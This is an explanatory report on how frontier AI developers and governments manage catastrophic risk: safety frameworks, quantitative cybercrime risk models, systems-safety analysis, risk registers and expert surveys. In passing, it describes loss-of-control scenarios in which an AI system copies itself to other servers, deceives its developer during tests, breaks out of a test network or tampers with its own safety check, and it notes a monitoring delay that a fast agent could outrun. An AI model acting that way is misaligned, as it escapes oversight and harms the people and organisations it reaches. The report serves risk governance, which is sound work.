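# Turning global AI risk into organisational controls: risk registers, thresholds and accountability

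## What makes a global AI risk hard for an institution to govern?

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause, or help people to cause, harm on a very large scale, such as an engineered pandemic or the collapse of a power grid. Laws and company policies differ on how large the harm must be. Risk management is a much older practice, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, judges how likely and how bad each possibility is, and reduces the risks to a level it can accept. AI companies began to apply this practice to catastrophic risk in 2023, and legislators have since built on their work. The scale of the risk makes it hard for an institution to govern, because researchers and politicians describe the catastrophe as something that happens to the world, while an institution can act only on the systems, decisions and people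 within its reach.

Most of the work falls to frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A general-purpose model learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, so its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it. The group of frontier developers has no fixed boundary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts a definition that compares each model with the most advanced ones, so an unchanged model can drop out of the frontier once others overtake it.

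A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that works on the safety of frontier models. Four threats recur in these frameworks. The first is that a model could guide people without expert training through making a known chemical or biological weapon, or help experts design a new one. The second is that models could automate or strengthen cyberattacks on targets such as critical infrastructure. The third is automated AI research, in which models do the work of expert researchers and could bring forward every other dangerous ability. The fourth is loss of control, which appears under several names. A system could escape human direction, for example by copying itself onto other servers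 or deceiving its developer during tests.

Companies' frameworks cover global AI risks unevenly. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but has no category for loss of control. Cohere's mostly covers other risks, including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

### Why the risk is diffuse

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the causes of an AI catastrophe into four groups: malicious use, a race between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems that people cannot control. A developer has a fair amount of influence over its own accidents and its own models' behaviour, but much less over a rival's haste and hardly any over the intentions of a stranger who gets hold of a model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that when many groups have a dangerous technology, the least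 cautious of them can determine the outcome for everyone. In their example, a team openly releases a system with biological skills, hoping to speed up research. If someone then uses it to make a weapon, the other teams' caution will not have prevented the harm.

Each kind of harm can also come about in many ways. For chemical and biological weapons alone, METR quotes three outcomes and five scenarios from Meta's framework, which vary in the attackers' skill and resources and the novelty of the agent. A safeguard that stops a beginner may not stop a well-funded laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and warn that AI assistants could multiply that number.

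Institutions usually estimate how often something fails from past failures, but AI catastrophes have no such record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) surveys unsolved problems at every stage of risk management and repeatedly cites this lack of historical data. Databases of AI incidents exist, but many depend on voluntary reports and so may reflect what attracted publicity more than what was probable or severe. For loss of control, there are no relevant historical data.

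Rarity makes a global AI risk harder to govern. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of a million deaths comes to 100 expected deaths a year, the same as an accident that kills 100 people every year. An institution would soon learn from the annual accident, but after decades without the rare catastrophe it could still know almost nothing about whether its estimate was right.

Most of the people whom a global AI risk could harm have no part in the decision to accept it. Koessler and colleagues separate business risks, such as lawsuits and damage to reputation, from societal risks, such as deaths and economic damage. A company that releases a model necessarily accepts some societal risk, such as, in their example, a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. Bankruptcy limits how much the company can lose, but not how much harm the public can suffer.

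There is little oversight above the companies to catch the risks they miss. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response to them. When their survey was written, in about 2019, the organisation overseeing the chemical weapons treaty had around 500 staff, and the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three. Rhodes and Kemp also describe an open debate over whether AI can be regulated as a class, since it is a set of techniques rather than a single technology. They do think specific systems and uses form a cluster that institutions can govern, and safety frameworks start from that narrower target.

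### The vocabulary and steps of risk management

Most of the terms come from two international documents. *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, contains guidelines for any organisation facing any type of risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it and has a working group revising it. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety provisions in standards.

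ISO 31000 and Guide 51 define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that might help criminals write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Under ISO 31000, the developer's risks include a lawsuit, a delayed launch and unexpectedly high sales. A hospital's loss of its records counts only if avoiding such losses is one of the developer's objectives. Under Guide 51, the assessment focuses on harm to the hospital and leaves out the developer's sales.

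The remedies also differ. In ISO 31000, "risk treatment" includes passing a risk to somebody else or accepting it. Insurance, for example, would protect the developer without reducing the risk to the hospital. Ziosi and colleagues exclude such options because these do not reduce harm. They take the order of the steps from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on the content. ISO 31000 allows a company to make public safety an objective but does not require it.

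Likelihood is the chance of something happening, expressed in words or numbers. For the probability of harm, ISO/IEC distinguish exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the damage. In the hospital's case, these would be its dependence on vulnerable software, an attack, and backups. The developer could plausibly influence only the attack. Severity is how bad the harm would be, measured in deaths, money or some other way.

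Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after safeguards are in place. Guide 51 so defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context on the basis of "the current values of society". By this definition, a developer that sets its own limit is making a judgement that belongs to society.

The process has five steps, and this report uses Ziosi and colleagues' names for them. Planning sets which system and which harms are in scope, and how much risk is acceptable. Identification lists the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the existing controls and the consequences. Analysis uses that list to estimate likelihood and severity. Evaluation compares those estimates with the limit set during planning. If the risk is too high, mitigation reduces it and the organisation assesses it again, repeating this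 until the risk is acceptable. Setting the limit first matters because a company that already knows its model's results and has a launch date will find it easy to persuade itself that the results are good enough.

Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems across the five steps and attribute only eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Nearly half arise where frontier AI strains established risk management or where developers' practice conflicts with it, and most of the others are failures to do what people already agree on. The tally is rough, since the survey is not meant to be exhaustive and a short list in one area may only mean that few people have studied it. Still, it suggests that much of the difficulty would remain even with better science about models.

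### From an outcome in the world to an owner

To turn a possible harm into a task for a particular person, an institution has to connect six things: an outcome, a scenario, a property of a system, an indicator, a control and an owner. A simplified ransomware case from the same survey covers the first three. The outcome is heavy financial loss among small and medium-sized businesses. In the scenario, a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages, so that attacks take less skill and time and succeed more often. The relevant properties of the system are its abilities to write code and persuasive text. A developer might then choose a test score as the indicator, a filter on malicious requests as the control, and a named manager accountable for the filter as the owner.

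Every link can fail:

- **Outcome.** Some harms, such as discrimination and violations of human rights, are hard to express as a likelihood and a severity, so a process that runs on those two quantities can pass over them.
- **Scenario.** Analysts can miss a route to harm that has no precedent.
- **Property.** Many frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, with less attention to who has access to it and which tools it can use, although both shape the danger.
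- **Indicator.** A test measures ability and not risk, and it can understate even the ability if testers allow the model fewer attempts or weaker tools than real users will have.
- **Control.** ISO warns in its definition of the term that a control may not have the effect people assume, and many AI controls are too new to have a track record.
- **Owner.** One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, and no standard method exists for listing who depends on whom and who is responsible at each join.

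Small weaknesses add up along a chain of six links. If each link had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the whole chain would have only a 53% chance (0.9⁶). These figures are illustrative, and real links are not independent, since a missing scenario leaves every later link without a purpose. The failure can also be hard to see from inside, because a manager may keep a filter in perfect order while criminals use a route that nobody recorded.

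### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to publish one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability to the safeguards each would require. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), eleven more companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks are a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

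At the next summit, in Seoul, more companies promised to adopt what had been the practice of a few. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". If mitigations could not keep a risk below its threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

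The commitments were voluntary and let each company choose its own thresholds. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies could define these by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. Developers were increasingly choosing capabilities, but the researchers thought it unclear whether such thresholds would keep risk to an acceptable level. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the agreement in the government's announcement and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

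Sixteen companies originally signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The official list of signatories was last changed on 7 February 2025. At the end of 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from ten of the original 16. Of the other six, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published none, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

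Some developers' safety frameworks lacked the promised stopping point. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, eight contained conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment; Cohere's had neither. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the frameworks that twelve developers published after Seoul, found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score only 54%. That was triple the median, implying a median of about 18%. Much of the wording was so vague that an outsider could not predict what a company would decide, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

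## How is a catastrophe broken down into events that can be estimated?

A developer can name a threat, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, without knowing how likely such attacks are or how much its own model adds to the risk. Risk modelling is the attempt to find out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) defines it as a combination of two tasks: building scenarios, which lay out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is. A manager needs the estimates to decide which of two dangers deserves more money, and anyone checking an estimate needs the scenario behind it. A model's score on a hacking test is only an input to this work, and the output has to be in units of harm.

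The analyst first chooses an outcome and a unit to measure it in, then names the person, group or failure that starts the chain of events. The analyst then lists the steps from there to the harm and marks each step that an AI system would change. Finally, the analyst estimates every quantity without the AI system and again with it. The difference between the two totals is the marginal risk, the risk that the system adds to the chosen baseline.

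### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. The outcome is the money that victims lose to one kind of cybercrime in a year, and the actors are 20 criminal groups. Each group makes 10 attempts a year, or 200 in all, and 5% of the attempts succeed. Each of the 10 successful attacks costs its victims $40 million, so the yearly loss is $400 million. Then the groups start using an AI model, which lets them work faster. Each group now makes 15 attempts a year, and 8% of the attempts succeed.

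| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 20 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 24 |
| Loss per successful attack | $40 million | $40 million |
| Yearly loss | $400 million | $960 million |

The model adds $560 million a year. The extra attempts alone would have added $200 million, and the higher success rate alone $240 million. The other $120 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. A developer that studied the two effects separately and added them would miss this $120 million.

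People who doubt the $560 million estimate can say which of the figures behind it they doubt. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that numbers make predictions easier to check. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its builders have reason to look for the mistake. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. A developer can also work back from a total like the $560 million to how well its safeguards must perform.

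### Event trees and fault trees

The 5% success rate in the example conceals a chain of steps. Engineers have two standard ways of drawing such chains.

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, such as a loss of coolant in a nuclear power station. The tree branches at each safety system, depending on whether the system works or fails, and every path ends in an outcome such as a safe shutdown or a damaged reactor core. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its outcome by that path.

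A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. An aviation engineer might start with an aircraft that cannot brake and list what could cause this. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If two causes are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, the resulting event has probability *pq* with an AND gate and *p* + *q* − *pq* with an OR gate.

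The estimate depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that emergency cooling fails only if two pumps both fail, and that each pump fails once in 100 uses. If the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. But if they also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance is about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the power supply. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11.

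The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale study to use both kinds of tree, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The combination, known as probabilistic risk assessment, is now routine in nuclear power and aviation (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five also set deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified scenarios however improbable those are. AI developers can rarely guarantee that a model will meet such requirements, because its inner workings come from training rather than part-by-part design.

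### Adapting the trees to AI

The same opacity makes the trees harder to use. An engineer can calculate how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a language model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares assessing AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Its method keeps the structure of probabilistic risk assessment but gives up precise probabilities.

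Assessors work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they trace pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one forward pathway, a system uses advanced reasoning to exploit a software vulnerability, which disrupts infrastructure and harms the public. Assessors consider weaknesses as well as strengths, because a system that plans well but understands side effects badly may be more dangerous than one that does both badly.

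The team then assigns each scenario to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The top likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom band covers anything less likely than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasoning, they use the highest estimate. The system's headline score is the highest risk level of any scenario. These rules stop a team from averaging away a serious danger. But a system with one scenario at level 7 gets the same headline score as a system with fifty, so readers need a separate tally to tell them apart.

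Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their spreadsheet tool was in early user testing when they described it, so the case for it rests on its design and expert reviewers' comments.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks down six risks without using numbers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage, and geopolitical conflict. It describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws the steps between them as a flowchart. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence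 is mass injury and death. The flowchart shows where someone could intervene, but not whether that would be enough.

### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has gone furthest in quantifying these risks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models with the same four factors as the invented example: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They chose the nine scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and attack type, keeping ones that were realistic, mostly familiar from past crime, and likely to become worse with AI. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

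The researchers used crime statistics and case studies for the baseline without AI, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a draft, and the reviewer objected to all three.

No data connect a model's test scores to real crime, so the team asked people to estimate the connection. The team used two public tests as key risk indicators, which are measurable signals that stand in for the level of risk. Cybench contains 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked what value a given factor would take if a particular task were the hardest that a model could reliably do. The answers can therefore apply to models that do not exist yet.

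The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and level of difficulty, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their figures alone. This is a version of the Delphi method, which nuclear regulators and others use when data are scarce. A computer simulation then repeatedly drew values from one expert's ranges at a time and combined them to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses.

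Experts could need weeks or months for one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five fictional security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was for phishing by amateurs, although phishing depends on deceiving people, a skill that neither benchmark tests. No single factor accounted for the increases. The estimated loss fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they had also given narrower ranges than the baseline's, which lowered the average. The effect of the narrower ranges is a flaw of the method and is not evidence about crime. Models have also improved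 greatly since then, so the results for "current" AI describe an older generation.

The nine human experts differed most over quantities such as the number of attackers and the size of losses, and these differences grew as the tasks became harder. They differed less over probabilities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to give a wider range, and some did. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

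The simulated experts can be compared with people only in the small-business scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when the estimates were multiplied together, and the two groups' estimates of the added risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In the invented example, a manager facing a tenfold disagreement would not know whether to use $56 million or $560 million. Eight of the nine results therefore come from simulated experts that gave a much lower answer than people did in the one case that could be checked. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and published them so that others could criticise them.

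The experts estimated average yearly losses, but people are bad at allowing for rare extremes when they estimate an average. Suppose the criminals in the invented example also had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single loss of $100 billion. That would add only $100 million to the expected yearly loss of $960 million, so an analyst who overlooked this catastrophe would still get the average nearly right. The SaferAI team recommends modelling such extremes separately, and suggests that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount.

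### The objection from systems safety

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to treating every accident as a chain of failures, because some come from interactions between parts, including people and organisations, that each work as intended. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes her alternative, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of each controller, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. They look for actions that would be dangerous in a particular context if a controller took them, failed to take them or took them at the wrong time. Last, they ask how each could happen, for instance through missing feedback or a mistaken belief about the state of the system. Timing is a particular worry with AI, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors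 Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), because an AI system may act faster than the people controlling it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside a generic frontier company, which they modelled from public documents. One weakness they identified was a 30-minute monitoring delay, which may be too long for an agent that works quickly. Even if the monitor raises its alarm on schedule and a reviewer reads it promptly, the harmful change may already have taken effect. A fault tree made up only of component failures would miss this accident, because no component has failed. The documents also named someone with the authority to widen a model's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it, a gap that testing the model would not have revealed.

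Defenders of scenarios can reply that an incomplete set of scenarios can still guide safeguards. Murray and colleagues argue that laying out the steps is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals bottlenecks. Suppose an attack in the invented example has four steps, each with a 47% chance of success, so that the whole attack has about a 5% chance. If the AI model raised the chance for just one step to 76%, the overall chance would rise to about 8%. A developer that knew which step this was would know where to put its safeguard, which would also hinder any unlisted attack that needed the same help.

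This reply is convincing for deciding where to put a safeguard, but it fails if a company wants to show that its total risk is below a limit, because every missing scenario makes the estimated total too low. STPA cannot show this either, because it produces requirements rather than probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues also accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly draw a different diagram and find different hazards.

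The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using the scenarios that STPA uncovers as inputs to risk assessments. An analyst could then quantify the scenarios whose steps can be estimated, but there is no agreed way to do this. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what that is.

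### Where estimates are weakest

Unlike a faulty valve, a criminal looks for ways around a safety system, so an attack's success rate is not fixed. Suppose that better defences in the invented example bring the success rate back down from 8% to 5%. If the groups respond by making 24 attempts each instead of 15, the yearly loss returns to $960 million. Real groups also change their methods. The ransomware gang Cl0p, once known for both encrypting and stealing victims' data, now increasingly only steals it.

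The SaferAI models capture little of this. They leave out new defences, on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner than defenders, and they assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. Both choices push the estimates up. The models also leave out entirely new kinds of attack and the extra criminals whom a higher success rate might attract. Both omissions push the estimates down, and nobody knows whether these errors are larger than the ones that push them up.

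Loss of control is even harder to estimate. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of numerical modelling breaks down there. Loss of control has no equivalent of cybersecurity's standard catalogue of attack steps. No such catastrophe has occurred, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past cases, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still immature. The usual baseline, the risk without AI, is also missing because people cannot lose control of an AI system that does not exist. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it extensively only on cybercrime.

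They make no such claim for diffuse risks that work through cascading effects over time, such as disruption of the labour market. An analyst can count how many attacks succeed. But when people and institutions come to depend on AI over many years, there may be no single event to count, and each step depends on how millions of people, companies and governments respond to one another.

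## What does a risk register record, and which risks does it leave out?

A risk register is a regularly updated list of the risks an organisation has identified, with an assessment, controls and a named owner for each. Organisations use it to turn the scenarios and estimates from risk modelling into assigned tasks. Risks left off the register tend to go unmanaged, because they usually have no owner, budget or review date.

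### One risk, field by field

The table below shows one entry, with invented figures, from the risk register of an invented developer. The developer tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. The risk is that an agent reaches computers outside the test, as agents at several companies did in 2026.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
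| Scenario | The steps from the system to a specified harm | In a hacking test, an agent that believes its targets are simulated breaks into a real company's network |
| Cause | What could set the steps off | An engineer leaves the test network connected to the internet, and the agent disregards signs that the target is real |
| Affected system | The model, its tools and whoever is exposed | The newest model, with hacking tools and without its usual safeguards; any organisation it can reach online |
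| Likelihood | How often the harm would occur without the controls | 0.2 break-ins a year, or one in five years |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | Usually $2 million in repairs; at worst, an outage at a hospital |
| Controls | The measures that lower the risk, and the evidence they leave | An automatic check stops any test whose network can reach the internet, and logs the result |
| Residual risk | What remains with the controls in place | 0.02 break-ins a year, or one in 50 years |
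| Owner | The person responsible for managing the risk | The head of security testing, who can cancel any test |
| Review date | When the owner must reassess the entry | 1 March, or earlier after an incident or the arrival of a new model |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the estimates to hold | 400 tests a year; the check does not depend on the network's own settings; the agent does not tamper with the check |

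The developer runs 400 tests a year and expects one in 1,000 to have an open connection by mistake, or 0.4 a year. It thinks the agent would attack something real in half of those cases, which gives 0.2 break-ins a year. The check catches nine in ten open connections, which reduces the expected number of break-ins to 0.02 a year.

Recording the likelihood both with and without the controls helps prevent a common mistake. A manager who saw only "one in 50 years" might think the check was unnecessary, without realising that it keeps the risk that low.

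The assumptions field is the easiest to leave blank, but a false assumption can invalidate all the others. If the check reads the same settings file as the network, an error in that file would make both fail, and the residual risk would be 0.2 break-ins a year, ten times the recorded figure. The risk would also rise to 0.2 if the developer began to run 4,000 tests a year instead of 400, even though nobody had weakened the control.

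"Loss of control" is too broad a scenario for a register entry because nobody could say which control would reduce it or by how much, while "misconfigured network" is too narrow because it names a cause but not the harm.

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal register, and the nearest public equivalent is its safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) resembled a register in one respect, its promised scorecard of risk levels for each tracked category before and after mitigation. But OpenAI defined the levels by what a model could do, so a "high" score did not show how likely harm was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative.

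Even the scenario column is often incomplete. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or prove wrong. The invented entry above does contain such claims, since an inspector with access to the logs could count the tests and see how many the check had stopped.

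### Why multiplying scores fails

Many registers replace estimates with scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, and rank risks by multiplying the two scores. A risk matrix shows the possible results in a grid, usually coloured from green to red. The matrix is quick to use, and people who cannot agree on a probability can often agree on a score.

Multiplying likelihood and severity scores works very badly for extreme risks. A one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, giving a product of 5. An accident that is almost certain to kill one person each year would score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, which also gives 5. The two risks tie, although the first has 100 expected deaths a year and the second has about one. The scores only rank likelihood and severity, but multiplying them treats a severity of 5 as five times a severity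 of 1, when in this example it is a million times as severe.

One fix is to make each step on both scales a factor of ten and add the steps instead of multiplying them. The rare catastrophe has a likelihood of 10⁻⁴ and a severity of 10⁶ deaths. Adding the exponents gives 2, and 10² is 100 expected deaths. For the yearly accident, both exponents are 0, and 10⁰ is one expected death. The catastrophe now correctly ranks above the accident, but the severity scale needs seven levels to run from one death to a million. With five levels, it would stop at 10,000.

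Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices have faults that better arithmetic cannot fix. Each band groups very different risks together, so a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the worst harms are also the rarest, a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a risk counts as "low" if both are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above it. A risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. A risk with 0.375 for both is low, but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. A manager who always dealt with medium risks first could do worse than one who chose at random.

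The matrix in this second example overstates the rarer and more severe risk, whereas the multiplied scores in the earlier one understated it, so a developer cannot correct the error by always ranking catastrophic risks one place higher. A register that holds both everyday failures and possible catastrophes needs to show the underlying estimates, or at least the ranges, beside any score.

### How national registers treat AI

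Governments keep national risk registers, which start from possible harms to the country, whoever causes them, while a company's register starts from its products. The UK National Risk Register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk and places it on a five-by-five matrix of impact and likelihood. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the top impact level covers events that kill more than 1,000 people or do tens of billions of pounds of damage. The lowest likelihood band covers anything below 0.2% over the period assessed. The matrix therefore doesn't distinguish the impact of an explosion that kills 1,100 people from that of a pandemic that kills a million, or a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

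The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuing pressure that wears down the economy, security or the way people live. Acute risks are discrete events, such as floods. In 2025 the government covered chronic risks, including AI, in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Chronic risks are not placed on the matrix because there is no single event whose likelihood officials could score. Some events that AI could make more likely, such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, have entries in the main register. But the 2025 edition had no entry for an AI system escaping its developer's control, although that would be an acute event.

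In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, published the assessment in 2024. It covers six hazards: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, nuclear war and AI. AI has its own chapter, but much of the danger RAND describes is that AI could make the other catastrophes more likely or disrupt the institutions that would have to respond to them.

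National registers can therefore include harms that no single company causes. Their weakness is that the government department that owns a risk may not control the AI models that contribute to it. For example, a department that owns the risk of a cyberattack on the power grid can prepare the grid, but it does not run the tests or set the safeguards on the model that attackers might use.

### What 272 experts would put on the list

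Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) began the longest public list of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. The team, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected and sorted risks from other people's lists. By 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 sources, in 24 areas that range from discrimination to conflict between AI systems.

A list that long does not show where to start. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess the 24 areas. They used the Delphi method, as SaferAI did for cybercrime, but ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and collected anonymous written reasons instead of holding a workshop. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

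The experts rated only the areas they claimed to know, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each area, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how bad the harm might be over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

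The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas. With new safeguards, it was still above 10% in five areas and at least 5% in all 24. The table shows the five areas the experts rated most severe without new safeguards. The last column shows which of these are among the threats that recur in developers' frameworks, namely weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and what the Frontier Model Forum calls advanced autonomous behaviour.

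| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards | Among developers' usual threats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | No |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe releases in an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |

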